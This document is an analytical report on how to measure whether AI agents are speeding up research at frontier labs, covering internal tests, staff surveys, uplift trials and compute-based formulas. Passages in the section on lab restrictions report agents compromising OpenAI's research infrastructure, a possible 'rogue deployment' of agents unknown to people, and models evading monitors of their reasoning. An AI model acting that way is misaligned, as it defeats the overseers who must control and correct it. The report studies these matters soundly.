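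Anthropic's figure for the share of research led by Claude rose from under 1 per cent in February to 26 per cent in August. The figure is weighted by how long the tasks take people, and it depends partly on ratings that Claude itself produced. Outsiders can use it to see what a company chooses to delegate, but they would need a success rate to see how the delegated work turns out. A company could have a low share and a high success rate if it gave its agents only easy jobs.

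### Tests built from a lab's own work

A lab can keep some of the realism of internal use in a fixed test by turning its own past work into tasks. The agent works with real code on a problem that somebody at the company needed to solve, and every model gets the same starting point and scoring rule.

OpenAI has used two tests of this kind. The first gives a model the company's code as it was before an employee made a particular change, along with a description of that change. The model has to write the change itself, and hidden checks determine whether the new code works. The second test uses problems that each held up a major project at OpenAI for at least a day, such as a training run that was behaving strangely. The model gets the code and the records of the run, and has to work out what went wrong.

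The second test is more relevant to the dispute over lab conditions. A public benchmark can't easily include a fault that took a team of experts more than a day to find in a system only they have seen. If a model can diagnose such faults, it has a skill the lab needs, and the evaluator knows the problem was solvable because people solved it.

Anthropic also has internal suites of AI research tests. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) says that the company's February risk report relied substantially on unpublished evidence, including these suites and the company's own monitoring for signs of acceleration. Such tests can also saturate, as Anthropic found when it assessed Mythos Preview.

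Unpublished research is harder material because a model can't have read the answer in training. In one trial, Mythos Preview tried to rediscover the insights behind some unpublished machine-learning work. It tested hypotheses, debugged failures and reasoned competently about complicated problems, and the trial's account describes it as a significant step up in usefulness for real research. It didn't reach the final insight, partly because of gaps in its ability and partly because time ran out. The result is a lower bound because the time limit was short. But the problem may have suited AI unusually well, since it was clearly defined, self-contained and gave quick feedback.

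That last difficulty affects all tests made from past work. A problem can become a test only if somebody solved it and recorded the solution, so these tests leave out abandoned projects, ideas nobody thought to try, and decisions that still can't be judged. In the example of the training texts, a test could require an agent to write the program that sorts them or explain why the run crashed. It would be much harder to test whether an agent can judge if the lab should have spent a month on the idea, because nobody knows what would have happened if the lab had chosen differently.

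The lab also has to hide the answer. If the solution remains somewhere in the code or the company's internal messages, an agent with broad access may find it. If the lab trains later models on its own code, those models may have already seen it. An evaluator can restore the code to an earlier date and block access to the messages, but each step makes the test less like the conditions it is meant to copy.

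Scores from these tests are useful for comparing a lab's successive models but much less useful for comparing labs. OpenAI's old problems differ from Anthropic's, so a model's score on one set can't be compared directly with another model's score on the other, and neither company is likely to give the other its code. The tests therefore only partly satisfy supporters of fixed tests, and also supporters of the lab baseline, because the agent still works on a set task with limited time and usually without colleagues.

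### When a lab restricts its own AI

A lab usually gives an agent more to work with than a test does, but it also imposes limits, some of them routine. The Rundown AI describes a case at Anthropic in which Claude found the fault in a broken data pipeline, repaired it and tested the repair, but then asked an engineer whether to deploy it. A sandboxed test would normally let the agent finish the job without asking.

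OpenAI imposed much tougher limits in the summer of 2026. On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, the company shut down the service that supplies containers, the isolated computing environments it uses for training. It later restored the service with significant extra restrictions. Compute for reinforcement learning fell sharply while teams adapted to the new environment. For two weeks, OpenAI paused all reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to release. Other research continued, some of it under stronger controls. Until 6 August, most of the GPUs used for reinforcement learning experiments on Astra-class models were used to test the safety and security improvements.

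The next day OpenAI tightened the rules again, requiring researchers to run Astra only in environments with higher security, because it had preliminary evidence that the model might have reached the "Critical" level for hacking in its Preparedness Framework. In the following week, the GPU allocation for Astra-class models in the workloads OpenAI analysed fell by another 59.2 per cent. The allocation for other models rose by 17.2 per cent, which made up for about 85 per cent of the loss.

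Those percentages imply that the total fell by only about 2 per cent. If Astra-class models had 100 units before the change, they lost about 59. The other models gained about 50 units, a rise of 17.2 per cent, so they must have started with about 293. The total therefore went from about 393 units to about 384, and Astra's share dropped from about a quarter to about a tenth.

OpenAI interprets this as substitution, in which researchers who could no longer use the chips for Astra found other uses for them. Colleagues' accounts supported this explanation. OpenAI concludes that debates about slowing AI development need to consider where restricted compute will go. The timing fits this explanation, but one week's data can't show how much of the shift the new rules caused and how much teams had already planned.

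It is also hard to tell how much the restrictions slowed research. Experiments per active experimenter still reached a record in August. But a small trial on an old model counts the same as a large one on Astra, and a researcher whose work stopped completely might no longer count as an active experimenter, so the figure could stay high during a serious disruption.

Labs will probably add restrictions as models become more capable, because the abilities that make an agent useful for research also make it harder to contain. METR concluded from its access to four companies that agents deployed inside them plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", in which a group of agents runs without people knowing. OpenAI found that Astra-class models could evade the monitors that read their written reasoning, mostly when testers told them to try. It also found Astra less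 likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to break security and safety rules.

An evaluator who wants to reproduce lab conditions has to choose which version of the lab's rules to copy. A test based on OpenAI's practice in June would have given an Astra-class agent permissions that it did not have in August. A test under the August rules would have shown what the agent could do within them, but the rules might change again, and someone who stole the model, or a rogue copy of it, would ignore them. A lab that wants to know the most its model could do should probably test it without the restrictions, in a secure environment, and separately report what its staff can do with it in ordinary use.

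### Six days of agent spending

The study by Kirgis and colleagues is the easiest to set beside OpenAI's figures, because it put a dollar limit on model use over a fixed number of days. Six days of agent use by one OpenAI researcher would cost:

| Researcher | Per day | Six days | Compared with the $3,000 test budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median, mid-August | $600 | $3,600 | 1.2 times |
| 90th percentile, mid-August | $7,000 | $42,000 | 14 times |
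| Median, October | $2,400 | $14,400 | 4.8 times |
| Heaviest use in the November report | $23,000 | $138,000 | 46 times |

The two August figures are minimums, since OpenAI gave them as "more than" $600 and $7,000. None of the amounts includes experiment compute.

The test's budget was close to what a typical OpenAI researcher used in August and about a fifth of what one used in October. But the whole budget went to a single paper, while a researcher's agents may fix a data loader, monitor a training run and draw charts for a talk on the same afternoon. If the median October researcher split $14,400 equally among four projects, each would get $3,600, slightly more than the test allowed. The same split would give each of the heaviest user's projects $34,500.

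The agents' actual spending further complicates the comparison. The two Claude Opus 4.8 agents used less than half of their money, averaging under $250 a day, well below what the typical researcher spent even in August. GPT-5.6 Sol spent its $3,000 in just over two days. At that rate, a little under $1,500 a day, it would have needed about $9,000 to keep working for all six days, less than two thirds of the October median. A lab could easily have covered that, and this is the only one of the three runs in which the budget itself may have kept the agent from writing a better paper.

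## Whether work done with staff counts as AI capability

Agents inside a lab have staff who correct them, which a bigger budget can't provide. OpenAI's researchers, for example, stepped in at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that their agents completed. Some evaluators would credit a task completed this way to the researcher and regard the AI as a good tool. Others would treat the researcher and the AI as a team, and measure how much more the team gets done than the researcher would alone.

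### What a colleague supplies

In the example of the training texts, a colleague might restart a broken server for the agent, or might notice that the agent's difficulty score mostly reflects text length, so the experiment is testing the wrong thing. Spotting the bad score takes research skill, unlike restarting a server, so an agent that depends on someone else to spot it has not shown that it can do that part of the job.

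Current models seem weakest at the judgement that staff supply when they steer the work. In METR's November 2026 tests, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Epoch AI tried six models on real tasks from its own work. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, not even the two that lead its capabilities index.

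The need for human steering also limits some of the dangers. A lab can run a thousand copies of a model, but it can't copy the researchers who direct them, and a stolen or escaped copy would have to work without those researchers.

### Speed without replacement

People who would count the team's work worry about a different danger, that progress will be too fast to oversee, which depends little on who has the ideas. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which concerns the company's February 2026 report, METR thinks progress could speed up massively if AI did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results, even if people still chose the overall direction.

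Suppose an agent never finishes a week-long project alone, but does finish if a researcher spends one day correcting it. A researcher who used to complete one project in a five-day week could now complete five, if the lab had enough chips. But the agent would score zero in a test without help, and an evaluator who saw only that score would have no warning of the increase in output.

Having a person involved does not guarantee oversight. A researcher who corrects the agent's choice of data may never read the code it wrote. The researcher is trying to make the project succeed, and a project can succeed despite a serious hidden flaw.

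Counting work done with staff as AI capability risks crediting the AI with human talent, since a brilliant researcher may do excellent work with a poor model. To account for this, evaluators compare similar people who have different tools and attribute only the difference in their results, called researcher uplift, to the AI.

### What the thresholds require

Whether AI work steered by staff counts as AI capability depends on what a company has promised to watch for. Anthropic and OpenAI each have at least one threshold that a model can reach only by replacing people, and at least one that AI could reach by helping them.

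| Threshold | Does work done with staff count? |
|---|---|
| Anthropic: models could substitute for all its research staff | No, because the people doing the steering are among those the models would have to replace |
| Anthropic: AI progress doubles in pace, plausibly because of automation | Yes |
| OpenAI "High": the equivalent of a mid-career engineer as an assistant for every researcher | Yes, because an assistant works under somebody's direction |
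| OpenAI "Critical": a superhuman research scientist, or a new generation of models in a fifth of the time | No for the scientist, yes for the faster pace |

People can easily mistake evidence about one of these questions for an answer to the other. Anthropic did this in its February 2026 risk report when it concluded that the risk from automated research was very low because Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily do the job of an entry-level researcher. METR agreed that the model could not fully automate research, but was "uncertain" whether that was enough to call the risk low.

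METR's own work shows a milder version of the same difficulty. When METR (2026) evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 before its September release, it asked whether the model would dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so while the company was developing the model. To answer this, METR relied mainly on how well the model handled long, difficult tasks. Over ten business days, it tested the model on five tasks, one of them a low-budget version of a public AI research contest. Scores on such tasks are relevant, but someone still has to judge how much a model with those skills would help a team.

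### Developers with and without AI

The most direct way to measure uplift is a randomised trial. METR ran one between February and June 2025 with 16 experienced open-source developers. The developers chose tasks from their own projects, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI, but the developers believed it had made them faster. METR later said that they had overestimated AI's effect on their time by about 40 percentage points on average.

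People still cite this trial as evidence that AI slows programmers down, but it was a single study of a small group using the tools of early 2025. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study* estimates what repeats might find if their results varied as much as those of trials in medicine and economics. They could plausibly range from 55 per cent less time with AI to 193 per cent more, even with no further progress in AI. The finding about self-assessment matters more today, because many later uplift figures come from asking people.

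METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. It covered more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) published these results in February:

| Group | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original developers, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% longer to 39% longer |
| Original developers who returned | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
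| New developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

For the returning developers, taking 18 per cent less time means working about 1.2 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.82). Both later intervals include no change, so the raw results are only modest evidence of a speed-up.

METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger, because the people and tasks that would have shown it were missing from the study. Some developers refused to join because they would have had to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put off others. Among those who took part, 30 to 50 per cent said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One admitted avoiding any task that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without.

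A few such tasks can greatly change the measured speed-up. Suppose a developer has eight tasks that each take five hours by hand and four and a half with AI, and two that each take 20 hours by hand and two with AI. All ten would take 80 hours by hand and 40 with AI, a twofold speed-up. If the developer submits only the eight ordinary tasks, the totals will be 40 hours by hand and 36 with AI, a speed-up of about 1.1 times.

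The trial had other problems that METR considered less severe. One developer finished none of the tasks they were assigned to do without AI. Others wrote better documentation or more tests in one condition than in the other, so the times did not always measure equal work. Developers who ran agents often worked on something else while they waited, then struggled to say how long the original task had taken.

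*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) tries to correct for some of the missing work. Its estimate of the speed-up rises from about 6 per cent overall to about 20 per cent under assumptions chosen to favour a high figure, which is still far below what many AI users report. But reweighting cannot fully make up for people who never joined, and METR suspects it missed the most active users of AI.

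Repeating the trial with higher pay might bring some of those people back. METR has also considered assigning each developer to work either with or without AI for the whole study, which would stop them from holding back particular tasks. But even more people would refuse to take part, and the study would need a larger sample to detect the same effect.

Even willing participants may no longer provide a good comparison, because programmers who rely on AI become slower at working without it. *Cyborg evals* illustrates this with a task that took an engineer 8 hours in 2024 and takes 20 hours by hand now. If the engineer can finish it in 4 hours with AI, the speed-up is twofold compared with 2024 but fivefold compared with working by hand today. The twofold figure is the relevant one for judging whether research has become faster, but a new trial would produce the fivefold figure.

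*We need to get serious about uplift studies* proposes that evaluators estimate how long a task would have taken an engineer in 2022, say 80 hours for a basic JavaScript interpreter, and then time a person doing it with the latest AI. Fifty tasks averaging an hour each would cost roughly $10,000 per new model. The method is cheap because nobody has to do the tasks without AI, but that also means the result depends on the accuracy of the estimate. If the interpreter would have taken 40 hours instead of 80, the measured uplift is twice the true figure.

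### A newer model against an older one

In November 2026 METR published a pilot study that did not require anyone to work without AI. It randomly assigned participants to use either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6, and asked them all to make the same fine-tuning script run faster (fine-tuning is further training of an existing model). Each participant had eight hours of active working time. METR reports that people with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

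The design also avoids the dispute over whether staff or the AI deserve the credit. Everyone had AI and could steer it, so any difference between the groups must come from the choice of model or from chance. METR could measure the newer model's contribution without requiring it to work alone.

The figure of 1.8 compares people's speed with Fable 5 to their speed with Opus 4.6, not to their speed without AI. If Opus 4.6 made people 1.5 times as fast at this task as they would be without AI, then Fable 5 would make them about 2.7 times as fast (1.5 × 1.8). If Opus 4.6 made no difference, Fable 5 would make them 1.8 times as fast. The pilot had no group working without AI, so its results can't distinguish between these cases.

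The choice of task probably favoured the AI. A script's running time is easy to measure, and models have improved fastest on work with easily measured results. Someone who had to decide which script was worth speeding up, or whether to train the model at all, might gain much less from the newer AI model. One task also can't represent the mix of work a researcher does in a week.

Counting only active working time makes sense for measuring how much more researchers can do with their limited time when they use AI, but it can leave out time spent waiting. If an agent works unattended for a day after an hour of instruction, only the hour is counted, even though the project took a day. METR published the pilot as a research note, which gets less review than its full reports, and presented it as a trial of the method, so at this stage the design is more valuable than the measured result.

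### What staff report

Labs have mostly estimated how much AI adds to their employees' output by asking them. In an early survey, Anthropic staff said they used Claude in 60 per cent of their work and that it raised their productivity by 50 per cent. Anthropic reported that by March 2026, the median respondent in a poll of 130 people across its research teams estimated producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without any AI.

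Anthropic also cited the amount of code its engineers were producing, which by the second quarter of 2026 had reached eight times its earlier level per person per day. The company says this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality. The increase could reflect much higher productivity, or a large amount of mediocre code.

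Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that nobody outside the company could tell what "four times" meant. It might mean that AI was as useful as having every employee work four times faster at everything, including meetings and thinking, or as useful as having four times as many employees, which would help less because people get in each other's way. Or employees might have meant only that last week's work would have taken four weeks without AI. An agent could write 90 per cent of the code without making anyone close to ten times as productive, since someone still has to decide what the code should do.

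On the first of these meanings, Redwood Research guesses that the true figure is about 1.55, and about 1.75 for research engineering alone, but says it has little confidence in these numbers. It also suggests that Anthropic employees who had thought carefully about the question would give an answer nearer to 1.5 than to 4, which a survey that defined its terms could check.

### Speed and value

METR has worked out why honest people can give such different answers. AI changes which tasks people choose to do, so the result depends on whose list of tasks the evaluator uses. METR (2026) calls the work that filled a typical day before AI "old tasks" and the work that fills one afterwards "new tasks", and expects that:

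uplift on old tasks ≤ uplift in value ≤ uplift on new tasks

In *Formal Uplift*, Cunningham and Whitfill (2026) derive this from a model of someone who divides a fixed amount of time among tasks to produce the most value. Suppose a researcher used to spend 30 hours a week on experiments, which AI doesn't speed up, and 10 hours on coding, which AI makes five times faster. The same work now takes 32 hours, so the uplift on old tasks is 1.25 (40 ÷ 32).

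The researcher uses the eight spare hours to build dashboards that would have taken 80 hours by hand. Without AI, the new week's work would have taken 120 hours (30 + 10 + 80), so the uplift on new tasks is 3. But nobody would have spent 80 hours on the dashboards. If they are worth only as much to the project as 20 hours of ordinary work, the week's output is worth 60 hours of unaided work, and the uplift in value is 1.5.

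The uplift in value is above 1.25 because the researcher could have spent the spare hours on more of the old work and chose something better. It is below 3 because a researcher without AI would have found a faster way to be equally useful than building dashboards by hand. Cunningham and Whitfill call work like the dashboards, where the uplift on new tasks greatly exceeds the uplift in value, "Cadillac tasks".

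People tend to think in terms of speed when someone asks about productivity, and METR suspects that Anthropic's staff have been estimating the uplift on new tasks. METR tested the difference in a survey of 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. METR asked how much more value they were creating with AI, in three different wordings, and also how much longer their tasks would have taken without it. The median answers differed as the theory predicts, and they fit a pattern in what lab staff have said:

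| Who answered | What they estimated | Typical answer |
|---|---|---|
| Technical workers, early 2026 | Value of their work | 1.4 to 2 times |
| OpenAI staff, 2026 | Headcount they would give up to keep their agents | Equivalent to about 1.7 times |
| Technical workers, early 2026 | Speed on their tasks | 3 times |
| Anthropic research staff, March 2026 | Output with Mythos Preview | About 4 times |
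| Anthropic staff, October 2026 | Speed at their own work with the best internal model | About 12 times |

The respondents worked in different places and had different models, so question wording can't explain all of the spread. Some of the rise at Anthropic between March and October must reflect better models. Still, answers to the two questions about what AI is worth were 2 or less, while answers to the questions about speed or output were 3 or more.

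People can still misjudge themselves when asked about value. METR looked closely at seven respondents who reported at least a tenfold gain in value on two of its questions. It could see public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. METR's own employees gave lower answers than any other group, perhaps because they knew how badly the developers in the 2025 trial had judged their own speed. They might be overcorrecting.

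Selection is another weakness of the surveys. Only about 2 per cent of the people METR emailed responded, and enthusiasts may have been more willing to complete a long survey about AI, whereas they stayed away from METR's second trial. The surveys' estimates may therefore be too high and the trial's too low, which leaves a wide range between them.

### Anthropic's February survey

The survey behind Anthropic's February 2026 risk report could have underestimated what Opus 4.6 can do. Most of the company's tests of autonomous work had become too easy for the model, so the company relied mainly on the answers of 16 employees. The crucial question was whether the model could take over the job of an entry-level researcher, or "L4", within three months and with modest improvements to its tools.

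The survey's lowest answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". As METR points out, a person who chose it could have believed the chance was 0 or 49 per cent. If all 16 respondents had thought the chance was 40 per cent, they would all have chosen this answer, and a company could have read the result as ruling out something its own staff considered quite likely.

Five of the 16 participants first gave a different answer. Anthropic contacted those five to clarify what they had meant and later reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold, although one of the five never directly answered the question. METR saw no sign that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard, but it read only summaries of the conversations. Even without pressure, following up only with people whose answers implied danger can reduce the number of such answers but not increase it.

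The survey's wording may also have influenced the staff who took it. The title mentioned the safety level at stake, and the opening line described the survey as one of Anthropic's main inputs for deciding whether the model had reached that level. A heading above the key question referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR recommended neutral wording, more participants, and either an answer option such as "less than 1 per cent" or a blank for any percentage. It also wanted Anthropic to state how long each participant had used the model and with what access.

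METR nonetheless agreed that the risk was very low, based on its own evaluations and on months of public use without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of research. Evidence from public use is unavailable for a model that only the lab's staff can use, which is when a good internal survey would be most useful.

The February survey and the March poll concerned different models, but their results could both be true of the same model, because a model can be unable to hold an entry-level job and still greatly increase what experienced researchers produce. A company that wants to know both things has to ask about each.

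### From outside developers to lab staff

Most of the better experiments have used people outside frontier labs, so their results could be too low or too high for lab staff. The developers in METR's second trial had a median of ten years' experience and worked on existing open-source projects with tools anyone could buy. OpenAI's researchers have larger budgets, sometimes have unreleased models, and often run several agents at once. METR found its time records least reliable for people who ran several agents at once, so the trial's method would be least reliable for researchers like these.

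Other differences would reduce the benefit. An open-source developer's job is often done once the code is finished, whereas a lab researcher may then wait days for chips or a training run. Familiarity with the code also matters, since AI may help little when someone knows a program thoroughly but could help a lab researcher a great deal in repairing another team's code.

If Anthropic's staff have a version of Fable 5 without the public version's limits on AI research, their advantage over Opus 4.6 could also be larger than the one METR measured in the pilot.

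Records of real work are another way to estimate how much AI raises productivity. METR examined 5,305 transcripts of its technical staff using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to see whether they could put an upper limit on the gain. A lab could do the same with far more data and without interrupting anyone. However, transcripts show what people asked an agent to do but not what they would have done that week without one, so they can also include work, such as building dashboards, that nobody would have done by hand.

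METR would like labs to survey managers, or staff who study productivity, about the value their colleagues produce, since these people already have to decide whether spending on AI is worthwhile. A lab could also repeat the November pilot on its own researchers. Twenty participants working eight hours each would take 160 hours of staff time, about four weeks of one person's work. Nobody would have to give up AI, and half the participants would only use last season's model for a day. The lab would need to include some tasks without a clear score, such as choosing which of ten ideas to pursue, and find senior researchers willing to grade the results without knowing which model was used.

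## How much of the faster progress is due to AI

A frontier lab gets more chips while its agents improve, so part of any speedup in its research may come from the chips. Using the lab as the baseline makes it especially easy to mistake that part for AI capability, because the lab's compute is included in the realistic conditions for judging a model.

Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (Josh You). Most of the money goes to research. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that serving customers took less than a third of the company's $8.9 billion compute bill for the first half of 2026. Denain and Wu, writing for Epoch AI, explain that a company uses its research compute to generate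 synthetic data and train models that it never releases, as well as for experiments and final training runs.

Anthropic's compute was already multiplying before its agents were very useful, so its earlier pace of progress reflects that growth. More compute can explain an acceleration only if research compute began to grow faster than before. We can't tell from total spending whether it did, because a company can also move compute between experiments, final training runs and customers.

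### From eight times the code to 2.8 times the output

Thomas Kwa of METR tried to estimate researcher uplift from the eightfold rise in the code that Anthropic's contributors produce per day. (Kwa gives the baseline as 2021 to 2024, not 2021 to 2025 as Anthropic does.) Besides coding, researchers also read, think, plan experiments and talk to each other.

To allow for this, Kwa uses a production function, a formula that gives total output from the quantities of the things that go into it. The simplest common version, called Cobb-Douglas, is:

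uplift = (growth in code)^*β* × (growth in everything else)^(1 − *β*)

Here *β* is the share of time that researchers spent on coding before AI. If it was half, and AI made coding 8 times as fast but sped up nothing else, the uplift is 8^0.5 × 1^0.5, which is the square root of 8, or about 2.83. By the same rule, a researcher who produced four times as much code and no more of anything else would be twice as productive.

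The result depends heavily on the assumption that coding took half of the time. Kwa chose one half because it was roughly the median of the answers people gave, and says this figure is quite uncertain. The same eightfold rise would give an uplift of 1.9 if coding took 30 per cent of the time, and 4.3 if it took 70 per cent.

A less obvious worry is that code and other work might not combine in the way the formula assumes. Extra code may be nearly worthless without more thinking to go with it, or it may replace a good deal of thinking, because a researcher can try everything instead of choosing carefully. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is low when one input can't easily replace another. Kwa recalculated the uplift for a range of elasticities and found that it hardly moved:

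| Elasticity | How much faster coding must have become | Share of time now spent coding | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (code replaces other work badly) | 23 times | 17 per cent | 2.75 |
| 1 (the simple formula) | 8 times | 50 per cent | 2.83 |
| 2 (code replaces other work well) | 4.8 times | 83 per cent | 2.91 |

If extra code is of little use alone, researchers will spend less time on it, so they must have coded extremely fast to produce eight times as much. That frees many hours for other work. If extra code is very useful, they will spend most of the day on it, and a smaller increase in coding speed explains the same output. The overall speed-up in research is therefore nearly the same in both cases.

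These figures rule out the most extreme bottleneck, in which every piece of code needs a fixed amount of other work before it is useful. In that case, a researcher who could code instantly would have twice as much time for the other work, and so could use twice as much code, not eight times as much.

### Wordy code and code of little use

All of this treats a line of code in 2026 as equal to a line written by hand in 2023. Kwa doubts this for two main reasons.

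AI may write more lines of code than a person would for the same job. In METR's early-2025 trial, developers added an estimated 1.83 times as many lines (range 1.22 to 2.57) on tasks where they could use AI. Dividing eight by 1.83 leaves about 4.4 times as much real code, and the square root of that is 2.1. In another version of Kwa's model, AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code. That version gives an uplift of 2.3 to 2.7 before correcting for the extra lines, and 1.8 to 2.1 after.

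The comparison covers only ten of the trial's developers, who used much older models, so 1.83 is a weak estimate. Kwa thinks wordiness can't inflate the figure much more than twofold, because most of the increase in output per person came after the last quarter of 2025, when AI already wrote most of the code. Output per person was 2.5 times the baseline in that quarter, then 5.8 times and eight times in the next two. The newer models weren't much wordier than the older ones, so most of that later rise must have another cause.

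People also use AI to write code that they would never have bothered to write by hand. Kwa's examples from METR include a diagram of how the tasks in a project depend on each other, and a complete reworking of a project's statistics for one sanity check. The time researchers spend on such code suggests that it has some value, but they may spend more than it justifies because telling an agent to build things is fun.

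Suppose half of the eightfold output is worth only a tenth as much as ordinary code. The total is worth 4.4 times the baseline (4 + 0.4), and the uplift is 2.1. If all the code is also 1.83 times as long as it needs to be, the uplift falls to about 1.55. The half and the tenth are invented, but the example shows how little adjustment is needed to lower Kwa's figure to the 1.55 that Ryan Greenblatt had guessed for Anthropic's staff with Claude Mythos Preview.

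Correcting other possible errors would raise the figure. If AI also made the rest of a researcher's work 1.3 times faster, the uplift would rise from 2.83 to 3.2. Kwa settles on an uplift of about 2.5 from coding agents alone, and notes that some colleagues at METR disagree.

Kwa thinks an uplift below 2 is unlikely, because it would require a very large correction for wordy, useless or merely enjoyable code, and little help from AI on anything else. But the invented example shows that two moderate corrections together would also bring the uplift below 2.

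### From researchers' output to the pace of progress

An uplift of 2.8 says how much more researchers produce, and the next step is to add the chips. Greenblatt proposes a formula for this in the Redwood Research post on Anthropic's claim of fourfold productivity. It covers software progress, meaning better methods and data that let a lab get more out of the same training compute:

pace of software progress = (researcher uplift)^0.55 × (growth in experiment compute)^0.45

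Both inputs are measured relative to what the lab would otherwise have had. The exponents add up to 1, so doubling both inputs doubles the pace. If researchers become 2.83 times as productive and experiment compute is what it would otherwise have been, the pace rises by a factor of 2.83^0.55, or about 1.8. To double the pace without extra compute, researchers would have to become 3.5 times as productive.

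If both inputs rise, their effects multiply. Suppose agents make researchers four times as productive and the lab doubles its experiment compute. The higher productivity speeds up software progress by a factor of 2.14 (4^0.55) and the extra compute by a factor of 1.37 (2^0.45), so together they make it about 2.9 times as fast.

Kwa uses the formula to explain how Anthropic could say in April that its overall speedup from AI was "well short of" double, even though researcher uplift was probably above 2. But Kwa applies the formula to all AI progress, while Greenblatt applies it only to software progress. Greenblatt estimates that about two thirds of AI progress comes from software and one third from larger training runs. Making researchers faster doesn't enlarge training runs, so software progress has to be 2.5 times as fast to double the total (⅔ × 2.5 + ⅓ = 2), which takes an uplift of 5.3.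 By the same calculation, an uplift of 2.8 makes overall progress only about 1.5 times as fast.

Greenblatt is unsure of the exponents and considers 0.7 and 0.3, in either order, somewhat plausible. The choice matters a great deal:

| Exponent on researchers' output | Software pace with an uplift of 2.8 | Uplift needed to double software progress | Uplift needed to double all progress |
|---|---|---|---|
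| 0.7 | 2.1 times | 2.7 | 3.7 |
| 0.55 | 1.8 times | 3.5 | 5.3 |
| 0.3 | 1.4 times | 10 | 21 |

Anthropic seems to have assumed something near the bottom row. When its staff reported a fourfold gain, the company estimated that doubling the pace of overall progress would take an uplift "roughly an order of magnitude larger", or about 40. With Greenblatt's main exponents, an uplift of 40 would make overall progress more than five times as fast. It would only double the pace if the exponent on researchers' output were about 0.25. Greenblatt suggests that Anthropic may have used an unpublished model of its own, or may not have taken its survey figure literally.

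The division into two thirds and one third is also shaky. Epoch AI warns that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change estimates of software progress by close to a factor of ten. Some improvements in method also help more in larger training runs, so a lab that trains a bigger model may appear to have better software. Todd raised the related possibility that Mythos Preview's unusually big jump in ability came from an unusually big jump in training compute. The model cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor and may have been about five times as large. But for the whole period it studied, METR was confident that growth in training compute did not explain the faster progress.

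### When chips become the bottleneck

Greenblatt trusts his formula only for changes of less than about 30-fold. The formula assumes that researchers can make up for scarce chips without limit, so a large enough uplift could make progress a hundred times as fast on the same experiment compute. That can't be right at the extreme, because thinking harder can't replace an experiment that takes a thousand GPUs for a week.

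A stricter formula keeps the same weights but makes it harder for one input to replace the other. With an elasticity of 0.5, it becomes:

pace of software progress = 1 ÷ (0.55 ÷ uplift + 0.45 ÷ growth in compute)

With no extra chips, an uplift of 2.8 under this formula gives a pace of 1.5 instead of 1.8. Even an uplift of a million gives only 2.2, because the second term never shrinks. Overall progress could therefore never be more than about 1.8 times as fast, however good the AI became, unless experiment compute also grew faster than before. If this formula were right and AI had doubled overall progress, Anthropic must have added chips too. Greenblatt thinks the truth is closer to the first formula.

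According to Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of Tadepalli's post, one researcher at Anthropic described being "only bottlenecked on ideas & compute", and no longer on code. METR nonetheless foresaw no significant bottleneck in experiment compute over the next twelve months. Both can be true if Anthropic keeps buying chips fast enough. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't check how the two claims fit together.

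Progress too fast to oversee is dangerous even if much of the speedup comes from more chips. Kwa assumes that compute triples every year, which alone multiplies research input by about 1.6 a year (3^0.45). If compute grew eightfold over two years while researcher uplift reached 3.5, the formula gives 5.1 times the research input, although AI's contribution would have only just reached a factor of two. Progress would rise by less than 5.1 times if new ideas became harder to find.

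### Working backwards from a doubling

Cotra works backward from METR's finding that Anthropic's pace of progress has roughly doubled, and asks how much AI must be helping researchers if it caused the speedup.

Software is only one source of progress, so software progress must have sped up by more than a factor of two. Cotra estimates a factor of 2.5 to 3 on reasonable assumptions, but widens the range to 2 to 3 because the size of the acceleration and AI's part in it are uncertain. She then assumes that researchers and experiment compute matter equally, which makes both exponents 0.5. The speedup is then the square root of the uplift, so the uplift must be between 4 and 9. Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55 would give a slightly lower range, from 3.5 to 7.4.

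Her last step raises the figure again. Researchers find the easy improvements first, and they run out of them sooner when progress speeds up. Before AI helped much, hiring and new chips offset the growing difficulty and kept the pace steady. Hiring no longer keeps up at the faster pace, so AI has to help more and more just to maintain it.

Suppose a lab normally makes four improvements a year, each of which makes the next take 10 per cent more labour, and hires just enough people to compensate. If AI doubles the pace, the lab will have made four extra improvements after a year. The next one takes 46 per cent more labour than the lab's hiring allows for (1.1^4 = 1.46), so to keep the doubled pace, an uplift of 6 at the start of the year would have to rise to almost 9 by the end.

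Cotra estimates an uplift of perhaps 10, though she says substantially more or less is plausible. An uplift of 10 means that each researcher works as if they had ten days for every calendar day, which would help far more than having ten times the staff. She notes that the figure fits the twelvefold speed-up that Anthropic's staff reported in informal polls. Those polls are weak support, because people asked about their speed tend to count work they would never have done without AI.

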